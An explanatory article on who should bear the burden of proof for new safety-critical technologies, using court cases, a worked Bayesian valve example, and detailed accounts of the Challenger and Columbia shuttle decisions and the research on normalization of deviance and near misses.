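# The burden of proof for new safety-critical technologies: use until shown unsafe, or withhold until shown safe

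## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on one side?

The burden of proof is the duty to supply enough evidence on a disputed question. Whoever has the duty loses if the evidence falls short. The idea comes from the courts, and people now use it to argue about safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do comparable damage. Examples include aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and, more recently, the most capable AI models. A new system of this kind is often ready for use before anyone knows how it will behave over years of service. The decision about what to do in the meantime often depends on which side has to prove its case.

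### Two rules for the same valve

Suppose a manufacturer offers airlines a new fuel valve. It weighs less than the valve now in service and should leak less. It has run for 500 hours on a test rig without a failure, and the engineers know of nothing wrong with it. But the old valve has run for millions of hours, and a 500-hour test could easily miss a fault that occurs once in every thousand hours. May the airlines install the new valve?

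They may use the technology under release by default, which allows use until someone shows the technology to be unsafe. They may not under withhold by default, which forbids use until someone shows it to be safe. Both answers rest on the same 500 hours, and the people who give them may agree on all the facts.

Industrial societies have used both rules. Chemical Engineering and News' *The Burden of Proof* describes a shift from one to the other. The public used to accept a new product if it survived in the market and nobody had convincingly shown it to be harmful, so technology was "innocent until proved guilty". The public then began to expect innovators to show that their products had no harmful side effects. Makers of cars, pesticides and detergents faced the same demand, although these products were already on sale. Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed withholding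 high-risk AI until it is shown to be safe.

### Burden and standard in court

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Black's Law Dictionary definition reproduced in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* also covers cases where there is no evidence or the answer is too difficult to find, which are closer to the situation of a new technology.

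The US Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a dispute when the evidence is close. In the late 1990s, the parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, rejected their school district's teaching plan, sent him to a private school and asked the district to pay. According to the Court's opinion, an administrative law judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents, although the judge's view of the evidence had hardly changed. The appeals court and the Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, and they lost.

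Justice O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, remarked that very few cases end in such a tie. That may be true of school hearings, but evidence about a new technology is normally thin at first, so it matters far more which side bears the burden of proof.

The choice is also a matter of policy, and Congress can make it either way by statute. When the evidence on both sides was equally strong, the US Department of Labor used to rule for workers claiming benefits for illness or injury. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won his claim for black lung disease under this "true doubt" rule. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) because a federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, which in these cases is the worker.

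The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strong the evidence must be for the burden to be met. American law has three main standards. A plaintiff suing over money needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for accusations of fraud and for deportation, among other things.

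The US Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) explains what the levels are for. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and the justices had to decide how strong its evidence must be. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The Court rejected a preponderance of the evidence because a person who is wrongly confined suffers much more than the state does when it wrongly lets someone go. It also rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and patients who badly needed care would go without it. It settled on the middle level. The concern about the highest level applies to technology too, since if no available evidence can meet a standard, the side with the burden of proof loses even when it is right.

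Courts usually give the burden of proof to the party that wants to change the present state of affairs. This rule is less helpful for new technology, because each side can describe the other as the one seeking change. The manufacturer of a new aircraft valve wants to change the parts that aircraft use, while an authority that bans the valve wants to change what a lawful business may sell.

Access to the facts is a better guide to who should bear the burden. The Schaffers argued that people should not have to prove what only their opponent knows. The Court accepted that schools have a natural advantage in information, but answered that parents could inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation at public expense. A manufacturer likewise knows more about its valve than any outsider. If outsiders must prove a product dangerous, the law has to give them comparable access to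 information, or they will lose for lack of data even when the product is dangerous.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

"The burden is on the maker" leaves a good deal open. Anyone who wants to know how a safety rule will work has to ask four things about it:

1. Who must supply the evidence?
2. How strong must the evidence be?
3. Who judges it?
4. What happens when it is inconclusive?

In a pure case, the side that must supply the evidence also loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Actual rules often separate these two burdens. A law might require the manufacturer of a new aircraft valve to hand over every test result, but still let airlines install the valve unless the aviation authority objects within 90 days. The manufacturer then has to produce the evidence, but inconclusive evidence counts in its favour. The authority could also choose something between approval and refusal, such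 as allowing the valve only on cargo flights or requiring an inspection every 50 hours.

It matters who judges the evidence, because evidence usually has to be interpreted. The manufacturer's engineers know the valve best, but they also have the most to gain from approving it. An authority has less commercial stake in the decision, but it may have to rely on the manufacturer to explain the data.

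People can also shift the burden of proof without announcing it. An engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 later testified that, in the meeting about the launch, he and his colleagues had to prove it was unsafe.

### What "safe" means

Both default rules depend on the word "safe", which engineers use to mean that the risk is tolerable, though most people take it to mean that nothing can go wrong. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of technical standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context under their society's current values. The guide advises against using "safe" as a label because it considers the everyday meaning misleading, and it recommends "protective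 helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Aviation has a similar definition. ANAC's *safety*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation authority, gives the international wording, which defines safety as a state where risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

William Lowrance, whose book is quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, concluded that safety comes in degrees. It also depends on the use. Under the ISO/IEC guide, designers should consider both the use the supplier intends and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. A valve safe enough for a cargo drone over the sea may not be safe enough for an airliner.

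So nobody can prove with certainty that the valve is safe or that it is unsafe. Either side can only offer evidence that makes one conclusion more probable. If the accepted level is one failure in ten million flight hours, a valve that meets it should run for 500 hours without failing, but a valve that fails ten thousand times as often would also do so more often than not. A failure on the rig would be strong evidence against the valve but not proof, because even a valve that meets the accepted level fails occasionally, and could do so early.

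The definition also mixes a question of fact, how large the risk is, with a question of value, how much risk people should accept. Two experts can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree over whether the valve is safe, and more testing will not settle their disagreement.

### Two ways to be wrong

Since we can't be certain whether a technology is safe, any rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. It may allow a technology that turns out to be unsafe (harmful release) or hold back one that would have been safe (needless delay). Needless delay can also kill, because if the new valve does leak less, planes keep flying with the leakier one during every month of waiting.

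The victims of releasing a harmful technology are usually easier to identify than the victims of withholding a safer one. If the new valve fails and an aircraft crashes, investigators can recover the part and link the passengers' deaths to it. If the old valve leaks and causes a fire while the new one is being withheld, investigators will blame the old valve, and probably nobody will attribute the deaths to the decision to wait.

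Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, base a general complaint on this difference. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* compares the two errors in a table. Patients harmed by a bad drug might appear on television, while hardly anyone acknowledges the patients who went without a good one. The table also describes approving a bad drug as an error that corrects itself and refusing a good drug as one that does not, presumably because a drug's effects become apparent only when patients use it. *Drug Evaluations* likewise charges that the American system largely ignores the good drugs it keeps from patients.

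The point about self-correction holds only where the harm appears quickly, someone traces it to its cause, and recovery is still possible. That excludes a chemical that causes cancer after thirty years and a disaster with no recovery. The victims of delay are also sometimes visible. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 empirical studies of what influences the agency's decisions besides trial results. One of them, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, covered 1977 to 2000 and found faster reviews where a disease had wealthy advocacy groups and heavy media coverage, with AIDS drugs as the clearest example. People with AIDS knew they were waiting for a drug and could organise, whereas nobody knows in advance that they will be on the aircraft with the leaking valve. Forrest and colleagues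 describe the evidence on outside pressure as limited, and ten of the 15 studies mainly measured approval speed, which is a poor guide to whether the agency decided well.

### What a clean record is worth

Supporters of a new technology often point out that there is no evidence of danger. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the danger was to show up if it existed. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper who smells no durian, a fruit with a powerful odour, and sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working before concluding that the shop has none. *Missing data as data* describes a town survey in which people report no burglaries, which is much stronger evidence about the town if 99% of the population answer than if 10% do.

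Probability theory makes this exact. Start with the odds that the valve has a dangerous flaw, as they stood before the test. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this evidence if the valve is flawed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the valve is sound. The result is the odds after the test:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one in five new designs of this type has had a serious flaw, so the odds of a flaw are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a flawed valve fails on average once in 1,000 hours. About 61% of flawed valves would run for 500 hours without failing, as would practically all sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.61. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.61 gives odds of about 0.15, or a probability of 13%. The clean record has lowered the chance of a flaw from 20% to 13%, which is only mildly reassuring.

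| Test, with no failure seen | Chance that a flawed valve passes | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 20% |
| 500 hours in flight conditions | 61% | 13% |
| 3,000 hours in flight conditions | 5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 hours in a warm room, if the flaw appears only in the cold | 100% | 20% |

A long, spotless record in the warm-room test is no evidence that a valve is sound, because a flawed one would have passed as easily. The estimated chance of a flaw after a test also depends on the starting estimate, which people can reasonably dispute. Someone who thinks that half of all such designs are flawed will still put the chance of a flaw at 38% after the 500-hour test.

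The decision about a valve depends on both the burden and the standard of proof. An authority that withholds valves by default might require the chance of a flaw to be below 2%, a threshold that should depend on how much harm each error would do. Another might release valves by default and ban one only if it is more likely than not to be flawed. The two would disagree about every valve whose chance of a flaw is between 2% and 50%, including the 500-hour valve, at 13%. Both would let it fly after 3,000 hours in flight conditions. But if the first authority kept the burden on the manufacturer and lowered its standard to "more likely sound than flawed", it would have approved the valve at 20%, before any testing on the rig.

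## Who had to prove what before the Challenger and Columbia accidents?

On paper, NASA flew its space shuttles under withhold by default. Before every launch, each contractor had to certify in writing that its hardware was ready, and three higher levels of managers then reviewed the evidence. NASA nevertheless lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven, to faults that its engineers had known about for years. Both times, the engineers worried about the fault ended up having to prove that it was dangerous. The fullest account of the decision to launch Challenger is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

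### A seal that needed a backup

Two solid-fuel boosters helped to lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, built their motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each motor had four stacked steel cases, joined by three "field joints" that crews assembled at the launch site. At each joint, a tongue on one case fitted into a slot on the next, and two rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the circumference to seal the gap. Putty protected the rings from the heat. At ignition, the pressure of the burning fuel was meant to push the putty inwards, so that the trapped air pressed the primary ring into the gap. If that ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the joint.

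In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure bent the metal parts of the joint apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that it would close the joint more tightly. They called this effect joint rotation. In flight it would happen just after ignition, while the rings were still sealing, and it could leave the secondary ring out of contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that it would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged.

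NASA graded parts by the consequences of their failure. In 1980 it put the joint in Criticality 1R, for parts that had a backup but whose total failure could destroy the shuttle. According to the entry, nobody knew whether the backup, a secondary ring, would seal once the motor had passed 40% of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall removed the R, which stood for redundancy, in December 1982. Without a dependable backup, the joint broke NASA's rule that such a system must survive one failure, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983. The next shuttle flew a week later. According to the Rogers Commission, several managers still believed that the backup would work unless the parts fit badly, although neither the new classification nor the waiver limited the problem to badly fitting parts.

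### Damage on earlier flights

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring, damage that engineers called erosion. They also found blow-by, where gas had slipped past an O-ring before it sealed and left soot behind the ring.

O-ring damage became common from early 1984, and managers justified continued flights by citing a safety margin. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. In January 1985 a flight launched with its joints at 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest until then. Hot gas had leaked past the primary ring in two field joints, and a secondary ring showed heat damage for the first time.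 Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

Three months later, the primary ring in one nozzle joint, lower down the booster, lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. It never sealed, and gas eroded the secondary ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Marshall defined a constraint as standing until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. This, too, put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that it required him to present data on whether the latest damage was within past experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. This test was easier to pass, because each damaged flight widened the range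 of experience.

Thiokol had also begun to measure the effect of cold. In a 1985 bench test, its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of the opening joint. At 100 °F the rubber kept up with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at the company, warned his vice president that July that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint and kill the crew. The company formed a task force, whose members complained of delays. At Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed in December to close the problem in the tracking system, and Marshall staff recorded it as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy later called this entry an error.

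### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA planned to launch Challenger at 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26 °F. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon and agreed that this was far below any temperature they had data for. In a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, they argued for delay. Two Marshall managers on the line later disagreed about whether they had heard a recommendation or only questions.

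The main call, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from participants' testimony, began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol in Utah, Marshall, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly argued that a cold ring would be harder and the grease around it thicker, so the primary ring would seal later. By then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over. He compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack, and using a warm one to pushing in a sponge. Someone objected that a flight at 75 °F had also come back with soot behind a ring. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the 53 °F flight was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He and a colleague had been trying to get more data on the rubber since October.

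Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53 °F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

NASA's managers objected. Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning and argued that the primary ring would still seal and that the secondary ring would be in position at the start. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said that with such a limit the shuttle might not fly until April.

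At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, until both concluded nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said a management decision was needed and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as the worst case so far and still seal, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would.

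When the call resumed at 11 p.m., Thiokol's managers said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and they recommended launch. Under the normal rule for a readiness review, inconclusive data should have kept the shuttle on the ground. Nobody on the line objected when a NASA manager asked for other views, and Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the call. The officials in charge of the launch decision never heard about the engineers' objections.

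Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January with its joints at about 31 °F. Hot gas escaped through a field joint on the right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

### Two accounts of the same meeting

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that a colleague had best summed up the meeting by saying that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the opposite of the usual position before a flight. Lund, who had changed his recommendation, testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim to be ready, but that evening the roles switched. Thiokol's managers tried to show that the motor would not work, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realised only several days later that the burden of proof had moved.

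Nobody could have met the standard Lund described, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly. The shuttle had six field joints, and five of them held even on the morning of the accident, so an engineer who claimed to prove that the joints would fail in the cold would have been wrong about most of them.

NASA's managers remembered the meeting differently. Mulloy denied he had told Thiokol to reconsider and said the company had asked for the break. He believed he had tested an interpretation of the data, as a manager should, and that the issue had been settled at his level. Hardy described a full and professional discussion in which anyone could speak, no different from many others about readiness to fly. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

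The managers had a reasonable objection to the 53 °F limit. It was only the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and the rings had suffered badly even then. McDonald could understand why NASA questioned it, but not how NASA would accept a launch below 40 °F, the bottom of the range for which Thiokol had supposedly qualified the motor. His argument was much simpler than Boisjoly's because it required no prediction of failure. Thiokol had not shown that the motor worked at 26 °F, which was enough reason not to launch if the technology was to be withheld until shown safe. Mulloy replied that the 40 °F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55 °F. McDonald thought this absurd, since such a mass of fuel would stay warm for hours while the seals froze.

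All these witnesses spoke after the disaster, with reputations to protect, and Lund had a reason to shift responsibility to his customer. But Mulloy's explanation fits Lund's account of the burden of proof. Mulloy said he had asked whether it was "truly logical" that the system had to be at 53 °F to fly, which was a demand for reasons to wait. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

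### What the temperature data could have shown

The disagreement about soot at 75 °F came from looking at damaged flights alone. Before Challenger, seven flights had returned with damage to the O-rings in their field joints. Their temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 °F, with three damaged rings on the coldest flight and two on the warmest. When plotted, the points form a rough U, and temperature seems to make no difference. In *Challenger*, a teaching note on the case, Cherry wonders whether people would have read the plot correctly if the warmest flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

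The managers left out the flights without damage because they thought these flights were uninformative about the effect of temperature. But undamaged flights show how often the rings survived at each temperature. The Rogers Commission included them. The following counts come from its flight records and exclude one warm flight whose boosters sank.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with boosters recovered | Flights with damaged field-joint O-rings |
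|---|---|---|
| 53–63 °F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81 °F | 19 | 3 |

The four coldest flights all had damage, compared with about one in six of the warmer ones. If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights were distributed at random among the 23, the four coldest would all have damage only about once in 250 times.

The leak test on the field joints could also explain the damage on the four cold flights, since all four took place after NASA had raised the test pressure. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, and Thiokol and Marshall both thought such holes caused erosion. Among the 15 flights that had the higher pressure throughout, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones, a pattern that chance would produce about once in 90 times. So the leak test does not account for the difference between cold and warm flights, although the numbers are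 small and anyone who divides the flights at 65 °F already knows which ones had damage.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what would have counted as proof that it was unsafe to launch Challenger. In their introduction, which Cherry reprints, they answered that any proof had to be a probability, since the O-rings did not fail every time. They used the 23 earlier flights to estimate how the chance of damage rose as the temperature fell, and combined this with an assessment of how damage could cause a joint to fail. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31 °F, and would have been at least 2% if the launch had been postponed until the joints reached 60 °F.

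Even with these figures, the launch decision would have depended on who had the burden of proof. A team could not have shown that the shuttle would probably be lost, because the estimated chance of loss was only 13%, but it would have fallen much further short of showing that the launch was safe. The joint was a serious hazard in mild weather too, since even a 2% chance of loss is one flight in fifty.

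The estimates use no data from the accident, but hindsight still affects them because the authors knew which part had failed, while people preparing the launch were also worrying about ice, high winds and rough seas. Hindsight matters less for the choice of temperature, which Boisjoly had already singled out. A greater problem is that the launch temperature of 31 °F was 22 degrees lower than on any previous flight, so the estimate assumes that the fitted curve holds at temperatures where there were no observations. The accident cannot confirm the 13% estimate, because a single failure, like a single safe flight, is also compatible with a risk of 5% or 60%.

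### Columbia and the foam

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint. Columbia was lost because insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch. NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 of the tiles that protected the craft from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Technicians repaired the tiles each time, and managers came to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem.

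The shuttle had already had a near miss in 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis and the hot gas of re-entry reached the structure underneath. A thick aluminium plate happened to be at that spot, and the mission's commander later said the heat might otherwise have burned through.

The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation shaped by hand near one of the struts between the tank and the shuttle. In October 2002 a piece from this ramp hit a booster on another Atlantis flight. NASA had classed the earlier losses it knew about as in-flight anomalies, which meant that someone had to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. This time managers rejected that classification and asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights.

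At the review for the first of those flights, the tank's managers argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the risk was no higher than before. They also wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that an unchanged risk meant only that foam was as likely to come off as before. Linda Ham, who attended that review and later chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, wrote in an email during the mission that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". Her duties required her to consider what this meant for the next launch. The agency was also under pressure to complete part of the International Space Station by February 2004.

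Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. According to a case study by NASA (2011), a piece of foam about two feet long broke off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Analysts found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could supply. Managers declined to obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. At a meeting on 21 January, Ham said there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. The board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

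Engineers therefore had to estimate the damage without seeing it. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply a projectile will penetrate a tile from the projectile's size, density and speed and the tile's strength. Its makers had calibrated it on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small projectiles and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. But nobody knew whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage from larger ones.

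The front edge of the wing, where the foam hit, was made of reinforced carbon panels. The engineers assessed these panels with a similar formula, based on tests with small pieces of ice. It indicated that anything striking at more than 15 degrees would go through. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not go through because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about that judgment. The team did no further analysis of the panels, and managers never received a full account of the uncertainty. The foam had critically damaged the panels, and Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

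The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, when the normal requirement was to prove it safe. They needed pictures to show that the wing was damaged, but managers who already believed that foam was harmless saw no reason to get them.

### What the two cases share, and what they leave out

Before both accidents, written requirements prohibited the fault that later destroyed the shuttle, but safe returns gradually replaced those requirements as the basis for flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. A run of safe returns is weak evidence of safety, however. If a fault destroyed the shuttle on one flight in fifty, there would still be about a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

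In both cases, the burden also shifted without anyone deciding to shift it, and it fell on people who depended on others for the evidence. Boisjoly had waited months for data on the rubber, and Columbia's engineers could not order a photograph. The precautions they wanted would have cost far less than a shuttle. In its first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Thiokol's engineers were advising against a launch, while Columbia's wanted information about damage that might already have happened.

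These cases show that moving the burden can lead to a harmful release, but not how often it does. Investigators examined them because two shuttles were destroyed. All six earlier flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint landed safely, as did every shuttle that had lost foam from the bipod ramp before the Columbia accident. No one holds a public inquiry when managers postpone a launch because engineers objected to a fault that would have been harmless. Measuring the error rate would require a record of all engineers' objections to launches, including the mistaken ones, and of what happened after each.

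On the morning of Challenger's last launch, 28 January, thick ice covered parts of the launch pad. Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle itself, could not predict where the ice would fly at ignition. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, told NASA that the company could not prove the launch safe, which was what NASA normally asked it to do. NASA's own engineers calculated that the ice would not hit the shuttle, and its managers went ahead. The Rogers Commission criticised NASA for apparently making a contractor prove that a launch was dangerous instead of safe, but it made this criticism about the ice decision, not about the O-rings. The commission called the decision questionable but found that the ice had played no part in the accident. The decision is on record only because it concerned the launch that the commission was investigating.

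## Why do organisations grow used to a known fault?

Diane Vaughan concluded that people at NASA had made a terrible mistake while following the rules when they kept flying with damaged O-rings. She based this on the documents behind the Rogers Commission's report, which she read in the National Archives. She had expected to find misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her recollection that the report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

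### How the limit moved

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarised her findings for people who manage fire crews. She describes a cycle that began when a booster first came back with ring damage that its design did not predict. Engineers treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate it. Managers accepted the risk in a formal review, and the shuttle flew and returned safely. The next time a ring came back damaged, the engineers could compare it with damage they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage could pass as well.

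Vaughan considers the first of these decisions the critical one, because the engineers had expected no damage at all. A manager told her that after accepting the first anomaly, "You can't go back." Each later decision seemed small and correct at the time, and people saw only in hindsight that the decisions all led in the same direction.

Thiokol kept the burden of proof throughout these years, but the standard of proof fell each time earlier damage became the benchmark.

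The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they are now. Engineers sometimes traced damage to a particular cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and corrected it. Several undamaged flights would follow, which suggested that the problem was solved. The bad damage of January 1985 came after three nights of about 20 °F on the launch pad, but engineers had no proof that cold was responsible and thought such a run of nights was unlikely to happen again. By the middle of that year, according to Vaughan, erosion was occurring on every flight, and this reassured the engineers because they had predicted it. They had adopted a procedure that pushed the rings into the right position, knowing that it would make erosion more likely. The correct prediction was evidence that they understood something about the cause, but they could not infer from it how much damage the joint would survive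 on a colder day.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The rival explanation is that managers knew the launch was dangerous but broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* lists several versions. In one, the White House wanted the crew in orbit in time for a live link during President Reagan's State of the Union address. In another, Thiokol's senior managers feared for a new booster contract. No one has proved that the White House applied any pressure, and Vaughan points out that NASA never allowed outside communication with a crew in its first 48 hours in orbit.

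Vaughan found evidence against the claim that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives by breaking rules and overruling engineers over a long period. She examined the three most controversial violations that the Rogers Commission had identified and, in a passage that Aerossurance quotes, reports that all three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". Members of the commission had thought a "waiver" meant that managers had casually ignored a requirement, when it was a formal procedure with its own paperwork. She also found that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves recommended the earlier flights with damaged joints.

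Vaughan also cites the managers' options on the last day as evidence that they did not believe a morning launch might kill the crew. They had a second launch window that afternoon, when forecasters expected between 40 and 50 °F, and would have lost little by waiting a few hours. During the private discussion at Thiokol, the most senior decision maker at Marshall was drawing up a list of people to call to stop the launch.

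This evidence counts strongly against the idea that managers knew the launch was unsafe and went ahead anyway, but it is a weaker defence of their judgment. An organisation that can waive a requirement can obey all its rules and still lose the protection the requirement gave. Vaughan says the engineers and managers kept flying because they trusted the secondary ring, although NASA had formally stopped counting on it as a backup in 1982. Boisjoly's warning to his vice president also shows that not everyone had grown used to the damage.

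In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure affected everyone, including the engineers who wanted to stop. Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline for the teleconference. They wanted a decision before crews began to fuel the shuttle at 12:30 a.m., because draining the tank again was slow and expensive. They divided the charts among themselves and never checked them as a set. Some of the charts had supported earlier recommendations to launch, and one piece of data suggested that the rings would hold at 30 °F. All but two of the engineers later agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers.

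The two explanations call for different remedies. If a few managers misbehaved, NASA could replace them and tighten its rules, which is roughly what it did after 1986. It then lost Columbia under different managers, after again accepting damage for a long time. That fits Vaughan's explanation better, since she had argued that the causes were budgets, goals and habits that the reforms did not change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reached similar conclusions, but they don't independently confirm her theory, because she worked for the board on its chapters about organisational causes.

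### What a lucky escape does to judgment

A case study can show that people worried less after safe flights, but not that the safe flights caused the change. Experiments can test for this by describing the same decision to different people and varying only the outcome. Most of this research is about near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly because of luck.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, depending on the version, succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, while their ratings after the failure were significantly different. The NASA employees and contractors, who knew missions from their work, showed the same pattern as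 the students.

In further studies, people who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. This could have been sensible, because a near miss is slight evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed. Dillon and Tinsley therefore examined whether participants had revised their estimate of how likely failure was. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

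The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. People could see the 1988 flight of Atlantis as a safe return despite a missing tile, or as a disaster prevented only by the plate beneath the tile. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* states that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

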